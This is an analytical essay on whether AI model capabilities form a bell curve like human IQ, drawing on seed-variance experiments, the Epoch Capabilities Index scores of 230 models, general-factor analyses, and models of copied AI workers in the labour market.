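When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At a 10% share, some models scored near 0% and the rest scored at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. At shares above 20%, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or higher. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model three times as large, consistently reached that level at a 10% share.

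The two peaks at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of error, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). But the models' general error in predicting text formed one smooth, nearly symmetrical peak across 80 seeds. So the shape of the distribution depends on what researchers measure, even with the same training procedure. The Qwen models split on a modest skill, mainly answering in the right format, and a score of 25% shows no knowledge of the subject.

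Making models larger doesn't always remove the second peak. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn that doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn that sing does move?" The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one. Models with three layers had scores that formed a single peak around 70% correct. Of the 80 models with six layers, each trained from a different seed, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, because the larger models applied a rule consistently, whether or not it was the right one.

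All these models were small or only partly retrained. The experiments show that random differences in training can produce two peaks in the distribution of scores on a skill, but not how often this happens in the largest models.

### Repeated runs of larger language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. This gave ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in error during training. But the models' individual answers matched only moderately, with a score of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

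Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models trained from five of the ten seeds at each size by the probabilities they gave to the next piece of text. Early in training the models became more alike, because all of them first learned how common each word is. They diverged when they began to use context, and then the larger ones slowly converged again. The smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had started. The models disagreed most on rare words.

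The same models show that single skills can depend on luck even when researchers train everything from scratch. One task in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds never learned to do it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size succeeded, but the skill appeared abruptly and at different times in different runs.

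Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words affect the next prediction. To continue the sequence, a model needs attention patterns that find the previous occurrence of a number and copy what came after it. When the researchers transferred these patterns from a model that had just learned the task into a version saved shortly before, the earlier version could do most of the task too. Larger models learn such patterns sooner and more reliably. The two peaks may therefore disappear for any one skill of this kind as models get larger, although harder skills could produce two peaks in larger models.

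At 7 billion parameters, differences between seeds are small on long tests. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten such models on 210 billion text fragments and varied only the starting parameters. The results on four of their benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | SD across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 |
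| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 |

The shortest tests have the largest spread, as we would expect from Jordan's coin flips. Ten runs are too few to show whether the distribution is normal.

Some newer results for larger models also show little variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without an extra first stage on artificial data, using three seeds for each. The extra stage changed the results in the same direction for all three seeds in every category of task, although scores on a separate grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points between seeds for the models trained without that stage. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated the later stage of training, in which models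 practise programming problems. The SD across three seeds was at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models.

An SD of 0.5 points is tiny compared with the effect of differences in training compute. According to the equation Mertens and colleagues fitted to MMLU-Pro, a model that scores 50% would gain half a point from about 6% more training compute. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but the amount of compute companies use varies by far more than 6%.

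Other experiments found much more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that random differences in starting parameters or data order can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated the later training of a model, changing only the random seed. The choice of questions on their 1,000-question test gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so a gap of several points between two models can come from the seed alone.

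A run can also fail outright. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight seeds of a small language model reached a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, although the training recipe was ordinary. Such failures give the distribution a long tail of poor results. Most of these failed models would never be released, since a company that noticed the failure would normally fix the problem or start again.

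### Drawing the design at random

Varying network designs at random is closer to the genetic lottery than varying only the random seed, because the networks then differ in how they work as well as in the chance effects of training. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every design in a limited set three times on CIFAR-10. Each network repeated a small module with up to seven nodes, at most nine links and a choice of three operations, which allows about 423,000 different designs.

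Most of the designs scored above 90%, and the rest were spread out below that. The best averaged 94.32%. A design drawn at random had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being the best one or one of the 11 that were nearly indistinguishable from it.

Individual design choices had large effects. When one operation that combines neighbouring points in a picture was replaced by a simpler one that does not, scores fell by 1.16 points on average. That drop is five to eight times the SD that Picard and Jordan found for seeds.

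Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, drew 25,000 networks at random from each of four sets of possible designs. A few networks had unusually low error, and the distribution had a long tail towards high error. The researchers also trained a top design and a middling one 100 times each. The difference in error between the two designs was large compared with the variation between random seeds.

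The shape of the distribution depended on the menu of design options. On one menu, the networks had extra links that let signals skip layers, and more than 80% of them had error rates below 8%. On a menu with the same building blocks but without those links, about 15% did. Two other menus differed only in the settings they allowed but gave clearly different distributions, mostly because one contained more large networks.

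We should expect a long tail of poor results when people choose a sensible set of design options and then combine them at random. Accuracy has an upper limit, and a random change to a good design is more likely to damage it than to improve it much. Severe intellectual disability adds extra cases at the low end of the human IQ curve for a similar reason.

Engineers can, however, change the distribution they get. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) describes a method in which they train 500 networks sampled from a set of possible designs, study which features go with low error, and change the set accordingly. Trying more designs also helps. When Radosavovic and colleagues compared the best of 1,000 random designs with the best of 100 from the same set, the one from the larger sample was better 90% of the time.

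### When chance produces a bell

Scores on a single skill can have two peaks even when scores on a broad test have only one. Suppose a test covers 50 independent skills, each worth 2 points, and each training run has a 50% chance of producing a model with any given skill. On each skill, the models fall into two groups, those that have it and those that don't, but their total scores form a bell around 50 with an SD of about 7. If a larger model always learns 45 of the skills and has an even chance of learning each of the other five, the mean rises to 95 and the SD falls to 2.2. This would explain why larger models' broad scores often vary less, even if some of their skills still depend on luck.

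Scores stop following a bell curve when many answers depend on the same chance event in training. Suppose 30% of runs never learn the answer format and so score zero on all 50 skills. The totals then have one peak at zero and another around 50, and adding more questions in the same format won't merge them. The results for the Qwen models with the 10% mixture were much like this. McCoy and colleagues' copies had a similar problem on unfamiliar sentences, because one rule about shared words affected a whole class of answers.

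Random variation in training is therefore most likely to produce a narrow bell curve when training is completed without failures, the test resembles the training data, and the score combines many answers that don't all depend on one skill. If the designs vary too, a bell curve also requires that no single design choice have a large effect, as including links that skip layers does. Even then, the limit on accuracy can skew the curve.

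## What does the spread of released AI models look like?

Released models differ far more than repeated training runs of one recipe, because their developers had different budgets, methods and aims and released them at different times. To describe that spread, researchers have to put all the models on one scale, which makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others.

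### Do models differ along one dimension?

A single dimension describes differences in people's mental abilities only roughly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Psychologists estimate such factors with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the largest factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores.

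The share of variance explained by a single factor is higher among AI models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor was enough, explaining 75% of the variance. According to Krakauer, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that a general factor explained about 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They proposed calling this factor general achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests seemed to measure acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

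Krakauer's own data cover 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, and among these the largest factor explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then compared models over time using four benchmarks. The largest factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards.

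Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. These models improved most on hard mathematics and science, so their strengths may have begun to differ from those of other models. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to show it, because four models tested on four benchmarks would typically give a largest factor above 50% even if every score were random. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor, and Haznitrama and colleagues needed only one factor even for their much larger sample.

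### What the general factor reflects

A general factor can appear when models released at different times are pooled, even if their skills are unrelated among models released at the same time. Suppose ten such skills each have an SD of 5 points among models released on the same day, and all ten improve by 14 points a year. Across models released evenly over three years, this improvement spreads each skill over 42 points, which adds a variance of 42²/12, or 147, to the 25 from the unrelated differences. Any two skills then correlate at 147/172, or 0.85, and the largest factor explains 87% of the variance. Pooling five-year-olds with fifteen-year-olds would produce a similar result, since the older children would be better at nearly everything. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age.

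Krakauer checked how much of the general factor comes from release dates. Date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of the five benchmarks. After Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark's scores, the largest factor still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. So release dates inflate the general factor, but something else makes some models better across the benchmarks than others released around the same time.

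Differences in size may explain some of the spread among released models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied how open models from a public leaderboard performed on 19 varied tasks. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and the number of parameters predicted nearly half of the variation in that factor. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that such a factor is largely a proxy for model size, which has no counterpart in human populations. Brain size explains little of the variation in people's test scores.

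The conclusion seems right in direction but somewhat too strong, because a correlation of 0.48 still leaves a good deal in common among models of equal size. The choice of scale also seems to matter. Even before adding the number of parameters to the equation, Kearns found that replacing the percentages with the logarithm of the odds produced two factors of similar size, with 41% and 37% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor.

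The factor need not resemble human g, whatever produces it. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of processing speed. Psychologists treat speed as a sign of intelligence in people, but small AI models are usually both faster and less capable than large ones.

Models and people also find different things hard. In one of the tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen boxes without reason. Eleven human volunteers averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, went from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information.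 Across the tests, only two of the ten models found the same versions hard as people did.

A single number can still be a useful summary of released models, but a model's overall score predicts its weaknesses less well than a person's IQ would predict theirs.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The most widely used single score for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It has to compare old and new models that have rarely taken the same tests. A benchmark that separated models in 2023 may be so easy by 2026 that every new model gets nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* with a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. They applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

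The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

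Software looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. It can compare two models that have no tests in common if each shares tests with a third model. The calculation uses no information about release dates, companies or training compute.

The formula depends only on differences between abilities and difficulties, so its results would stay the same if we added 100 to all of them, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

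Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the ECI to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad ability behind many tasks. But unlike IQ scoring, the ECI does not convert a model's rank to a point on a normal curve, and its calculation starts by treating all abilities over a wide range as equally likely. So if the ECI scores of a group of models form a bell curve, the scoring method did not impose that shape.

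The formula still determines the spacing of the scale. According to the *FAQ*, ten points should in theory mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Boring's objection to mental tests applies here, since no outside evidence shows that the steps are equal. In effect, the ECI measures ability by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, as Mertens and colleagues did for MMLU-Pro. That makes it a fair scale for testing whether there is a bell curve, because the best argument for one also uses a logarithmic scale.

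Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses pictures, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Still, the single number explained, on average, 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

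### The shape of 230 scores

In September 2026 Epoch AI published the scores of 230 models released between February 2023 and August 2026. Grouped by score and year of release, they are distributed as follows:

| ECI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to August) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 90–99 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 100–109 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 110–119 | 14 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
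| 120–129 | 3 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 130–139 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 | 29 |
| 140–149 | 0 | 1 | 34 | 23 | 58 |
| 150–159 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 31 | 37 |
| 160 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 230 |

The combined distribution in the last column is not a bell curve. The number of models rises slowly from the lowest scores and peaks in the 140s, and no model scores far above 160. The mean is 130, the median about 135 and the SD 21. The lowest score, 54, is 3.6 SDs below the mean, while the highest, 162, is only 1.5 SDs above it. If the scores followed a normal curve with this mean and SD, about 14 models would score above 162.

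The ten best models in the table lie within 5.4 points of one another, whereas in training compute the largest models stood far out in a long right tail. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points either way.

The lower tail is longer but less certain. The lowest score, 54, belongs to an early model with 7 billion parameters, and its 90% interval runs from 33 to 72. The next lowest, 63, belongs to a small model built for programming. Epoch AI warns that specialised models can get low scores even when they are very capable in their own field.

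### Why pooling release dates gives a sharp edge

The lopsided shape comes mostly from combining models released in different years. In these data, the year of release alone accounts for 78% of the variance in scores.

Suppose models differ only by release date, with one coming out each month and each scoring exactly 1 point higher than the last. After five years there are 60 models, one at each score from 101 to 160. The distribution is flat and ends abruptly at the newest model. Its mean is 130.5 and its SD is 17.3, so the newest model is only 1.7 SDs above the mean. That gap stays at about 1.7 SDs however long the process continues, because the SD grows in step with the range. A year later the best score is 172 and the mean is 136.5, although none of the original 60 models has changed.

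More generally, the number of models at each point on the scale depends on two rates:

models per point = models released per year / points gained per year

If companies release 60 models a year and ability rises by 15 points a year, there will be 4 models per point, or 40 in a ten-point band. A band will hold more models if releases speed up or progress slows. Both seem to have contributed to the peak in the 140s. Epoch AI's list has nearly as many models from the first eight months of 2026 as from all of 2025, and the median rose by about 20 points from 2024 to 2025 but by only 10 from 2025 to 2026. Part of that slowdown appears only because the 2026 figures stop in August. The band from 150 to 159 is still filling up, because many companies' newest models fall in it.

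Real models released at the same time also differ from one another, which blurs the edges of the flat distribution. If the models released at any one time followed a bell curve with an SD of 5, the upper edge would become a slope about 10 to 20 points wide. The lower edge would blur by the same amount if every model since the start of the period were equally likely to have been scored.

Treating the pooled distribution as a fixed bell curve will produce poor forecasts. The 112 models in the table from 2023 and 2024 have a mean of 112 and an SD of 16. On a normal curve with those values, about one model in 25,000 would reach 174, nearly 4 SDs above the mean. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave that score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, less than two years after the last of those 112 models came out. This did not require extraordinary luck, because the distribution of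 scores for new models had changed.

### Models of the same year

Models of roughly the same age make a fairer comparison with people. The 58 models from 2026 score between 142 and 162, with a mean of 152 and an SD of 5.3. Five-point bands, from lowest to highest, contain 6, 17, 16, 15 and 4 models. A normal curve with the same mean and SD would give about 6, 15, 21, 13 and 4. With so few models, chance could easily account for the differences.

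The 2026 models are therefore compatible with a bell curve, but also with the flat-topped hump that would result if compute were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Telling the two apart would take several hundred models. Progress during the year also explains some of the width. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have risen nearly 8 points between the first and last of these releases, which would account for about a sixth of the variance if the releases were evenly spaced in time.

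The hump would not be symmetric on every scale. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held for the 2026 models, one SD would mean about double the time horizon, and the best models could handle tasks about 16 times as long as the weakest could. A bell curve in ECI points would then be a lognormal distribution in hours of work.

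### The models that are missing

Epoch AI's list is not a random sample of released models. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results, after adjustment, fall between 10% and 90%, and it concentrates on models that might be at the frontier. This leaves many minor models without a score. For example, Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, two small open models from September 2024, without an ECI score.

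These omissions make the recent spread look narrower than it is. The SD within a single year's models fell from 14 points in 2023 to 5 in 2026, but the 2023 list includes models with as few as 1.3 billion parameters, while the weakest model on the 2026 list, Google's Gemma 4 31B, has 31 billion. The fall is therefore weak evidence that developers are converging. If Epoch AI scored every small model released in 2026, the lower tail would surely be longer, and the peak might shift to a lower score.

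The top of the distribution is also incomplete, because leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, as Epoch AI notes. The sharp upper edge is therefore the limit of what companies have released, and the best existing models may lie some way beyond it. Developers can also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would raise some scores without a matching gain in ability.

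### The frontier and the models behind it

The upper edge has been moving faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that held the record when they came out. Among non-reasoning models, the record rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The record has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024.

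Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, ahead of even this faster trend. The trend line reaches about 168 in early November 2026, and 174 is at the top of its 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with Fable 5.2.

The best models have been close together for some time. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another on the study's original scale. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so that gap equalled about four months of progress. The ten best models in the September 2026 table are about as close, spanning the equivalent of four or five months.

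Open models are somewhat further behind. Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed one on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). The open models were four months behind. The four-month estimate counts an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the delay is six months. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 found a delay of three months.

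The true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than the measured one. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. The comparison also excludes closed models that companies have not released.

An 8-point gap would not necessarily split the scores into two peaks. Under the rule Schilling and colleagues proved for heights, two groups with an SD of 5 would need means more than 10 points apart to form two peaks. The 8 points are also the gap between the best open model and the best closed one, not between the two groups' averages. The 2026 scores form a single broad hump, in which the best open models overlap with closed models built to be smaller and cheaper.

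### A much faster Flynn effect

Human IQ scores have risen over time too, by about 3 points a decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. The published average stays at 100 because test publishers periodically give the tests to a new representative sample and rescale the scores.

The Flynn effect is too slow to distort the bell curve noticeably, because average scores change much less from one birth year to the next than scores vary among people of the same age. Suppose researchers gave the same test to people born over a period of 50 years, without adjusting for date of birth, and the average rose by 15 points from the oldest to the youngest. If each birth year had an SD of 15, the whole group would have an SD of 15.6, and its scores would still be almost exactly normally distributed.

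Relative to the spread of scores, the AI frontier moves much faster than the human average. At the Flynn effect's pace, the human average takes 50 years to move by one SD. At 14 points a year, the AI frontier moves by one SD of the 2026 models in less than five months. Moving by one SD of the 2023 models, which were more spread out, would take a year.

A model's standing among its peers therefore doesn't last. The original GPT-4's ECI score of 126 was the highest of any 2023 model and 1.7 SDs above that year's average. Among 2026 models, the same score is 4.8 SDs below average. A person who scored 1.7 SDs above average on an IQ test in 1950 would still be above average by 2026 standards, even if the Flynn effect had continued without a break.

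## Does the answer change if running copies are counted?

Counting each released model once gives an obscure research model the same weight as one that millions of people use every day. If we count running copies instead, the single broad hump becomes a few tall spikes, one for each popular model. This distribution looks even less like the human curve because it depends on prices and customers' choices as well as the models' abilities.

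Each person is a separate draw from the human distribution, with a new combination of genes and upbringing, so another million births fill in the curve a little more. Copies of a model all have the same parameters, so running another million of them only makes that model's spike taller.

### Five models and ten million copies

Suppose ten million copies of five models, A to E, are running, and the models' abilities range from 120 to 160 on some scale. Then the company behind E cuts its price, and three million users of B switch to E.

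| Model | Ability | Copies before the price cut | Copies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| B | 130 | 4.5 million | 1.5 million |
| C | 140 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| D | 150 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| E | 160 | 0.5 million | 3.5 million |

The models have a mean of 140 and an SD of 14 when each is counted once. When every copy running before the price cut is counted, the mean is 137 and the SD is 9.5. A normal curve with those values would put nearly a third of the copies between 131 and 139, but none are in that range.

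After the price cut, the mean is 146 and the tallest spike has moved from 130 to 160, although nobody has trained a new model or improved an old one. The distribution of human intelligence can't shift this way, because people can't switch to a different brain.

### How many copies there are, and of what

A running copy could mean a loaded set of model parameters or a single conversation or task in progress. A server loads the parameters once and then works on many requests at the same time, so a company can have far more conversations in progress than loaded sets of parameters. A conversation or task in progress is the closest counterpart to one person at work.

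No company publishes a count of running copies, but estimates of computing capacity give some idea. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers two recent types of Nvidia chip, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, they could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a second, depending on how much the model has to read for each request. At 35 tokens a second per conversation, the minimum speed Epoch AI assumes users want, the chips could serve between 14 million and 570 million conversations at once.

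Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do the work of 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and only on tasks that the model can do at all. The estimate combines two methods. The first divides GPT-5's output, perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day, by the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens that a person thinks through in eight hours, which gives 80 million people. The second uses the much larger number of tokens that GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of software tasks, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million.

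The best public data on how use is divided between models come from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. In one week in late October 2026, its most used model was a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 35.4 trillion tokens. That was 29% of the total for the ten most used models, and the older version had another 14%. Models from four companies received 76% of all requests in the week beginning October 19, and models from nine companies received 92%.

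The spikes also move quickly from one model to another. Use of the new DeepSeek version grew almost fivefold in that week, while use of the old version fell by 41%. Space Bunny Alpha, a model from an anonymous developer, was the third most used of the month but not among the ten most used of the week.

But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Its ten busiest models processed about 17 trillion tokens in a day, only 4% of the worldwide total that Epoch AI cited in May, and worldwide use has been growing about tenfold a year. Most people use a company's own app or search engine, and Google alone handled about a quarter of the worldwide total. Token counts also include the text that models read, so they are a rough guide to the number of copies. The shares could be very different elsewhere, though use is unlikely to be spread evenly across hundreds of models.

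### Hanson's clans

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a society of copied minds called "ems", which are computer emulations of scanned human brains. All the copies of one person form a clan, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, each clan might have billions or even trillions of members.

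Hanson reasons from competition for jobs. The best human lawyer can take only so many cases, which leaves plenty of work for the second best and the thousandth best. If employers could copy the best lawyer, they would have no reason to hire the second best at the same price. Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single em and then "make a billion copies who are all good lawyers". A clan could win most of a market with a small advantage that would earn a person only a slightly higher salary.

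Several things follow in Hanson's account:

- The typical em is about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.
- Ems who get wages earn about the same as one another, mostly within a factor of four of the cost of their hardware.
- Inequality between individual wages shrinks, while firms, families and cities become more unequal.
- Employers want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary very little, because they can train many ems and copy only the one who turns out best.

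Suppose employers copied only the 1,000 people with the highest IQs out of 8 billion, and suppose the normal curve held that far out, which is doubtful. All 1,000 would score above 177, and half would be within about 2 points of that cutoff. The copies would then form a narrow cluster at the far right of the human range, even though the originals came from a bell curve. Hanson's employers select for productivity rather than IQ, but the effect would be similar.

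Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. That now looks wrong, since language models already do much skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. The argument about copying doesn't depend on that order and, if anything, applies more strongly to language models, because one general model can take on jobs that Hanson divides among many clans.

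### One level of knowledge for every machine

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, build the same contrast into a mathematical model of the labour market. Each person has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, the share of problems they can solve alone. Human levels are spread continuously over this range. Every AI agent has the same level, z_AI, and firms can rent as many agents as the available computing power can run.

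People work alone or in teams. In a team, workers try to solve problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends a time h on each request. A solver can therefore support this many workers of level z:

n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If each request takes half a unit of the solver's time and workers can solve 60% of problems alone, one solver can support five workers. More knowledgeable workers ask for help less often, so one solver can support more of them.

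Ide and Talamàs defend the single level of AI knowledge by pointing out that all AI agents compete for the same computing power. If two models need equal amounts of it, every firm will choose the better one. But a less knowledgeable person still has a full day of work to sell, and nobody can transfer those hours to an expert.

The effect on wages depends on where the AI spike falls within the human range. The table applies their formulas to a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with h = 0.5. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

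| Person's knowledge | Wage before AI | Wage with AI at 0.425 | Wage with AI at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.425 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

People with the same level of knowledge as the AI always lose, because firms can rent a perfect substitute for them. The least knowledgeable people lose if the AI competes with them for routine work, and gain if it is good enough to help them with hard problems. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases by supervising cheap AI workers. These results apply to AI that can work independently. If it can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, but the economy produces less.

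The spike produces these results. If AI agents had the same spread of knowledge as people, adding them would be like enlarging the population without changing its make-up. Each level of knowledge would be as scarce as before, so in this model wages would stay the same.

The assumption of a single level is too simple for the current market. The four most used models on OpenRouter in the October week all had "Flash" in their names, a label developers usually give to smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 came seventh. Ide and Talamàs allow for this in an extension where weaker models remain in use if they need much less computing power. Counting running copies therefore gives several spikes rather than one, and the tallest need not belong to the most capable model.

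### What widens a spike

Copies with identical parameters don't always perform equally well. The biggest measured difference comes from how much computation a copy uses to answer. Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before they reply.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for one OpenAI model at five effort settings on an index that combines many tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the same settings on a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize ran the model with two kinds of supporting software. The standard software carries forward notes the model selects, while OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

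| Effort | Index score | Minutes per index task | ARC-AGI-3, standard software | ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the index, the median for models in a similar price range is 44. The same parameters therefore score slightly below that median at low effort and among the best at maximum effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar range. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 58 at low effort and 66 at maximum, where it used 11 times as many tokens. Its four nearest rivals had best scores between 61 and 63, so the effort setting alone could move Fable 5.1 from behind all four to ahead of them.

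More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to "none" and the standard software, twice its score at low effort. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that another model's programming results rose from 76.7% at low effort to 89.8% at high effort, then fell to about 88% at the two highest settings.

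The software around a model can matter even more than effort. Switching to OpenAI's adapter raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort, and almost eliminated the differences between effort settings. Copies with good tools may therefore perform much more alike than copies without them, at least on tasks that the tools make easy.

The wording of instructions seems to matter less, at least for simple questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the options changed the panel's accuracy by less than 1 point. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it by about 3 points. Instructions that supply a missing document or explain a company's procedures could have a much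 larger effect.

Developers and customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further for a particular purpose. This changes the parameters, so it adds a new spike near the old one. Finally, copies choose words partly at random, which spreads their scores into a narrow bell curve, much as chance did in Jordan's repeated training runs.

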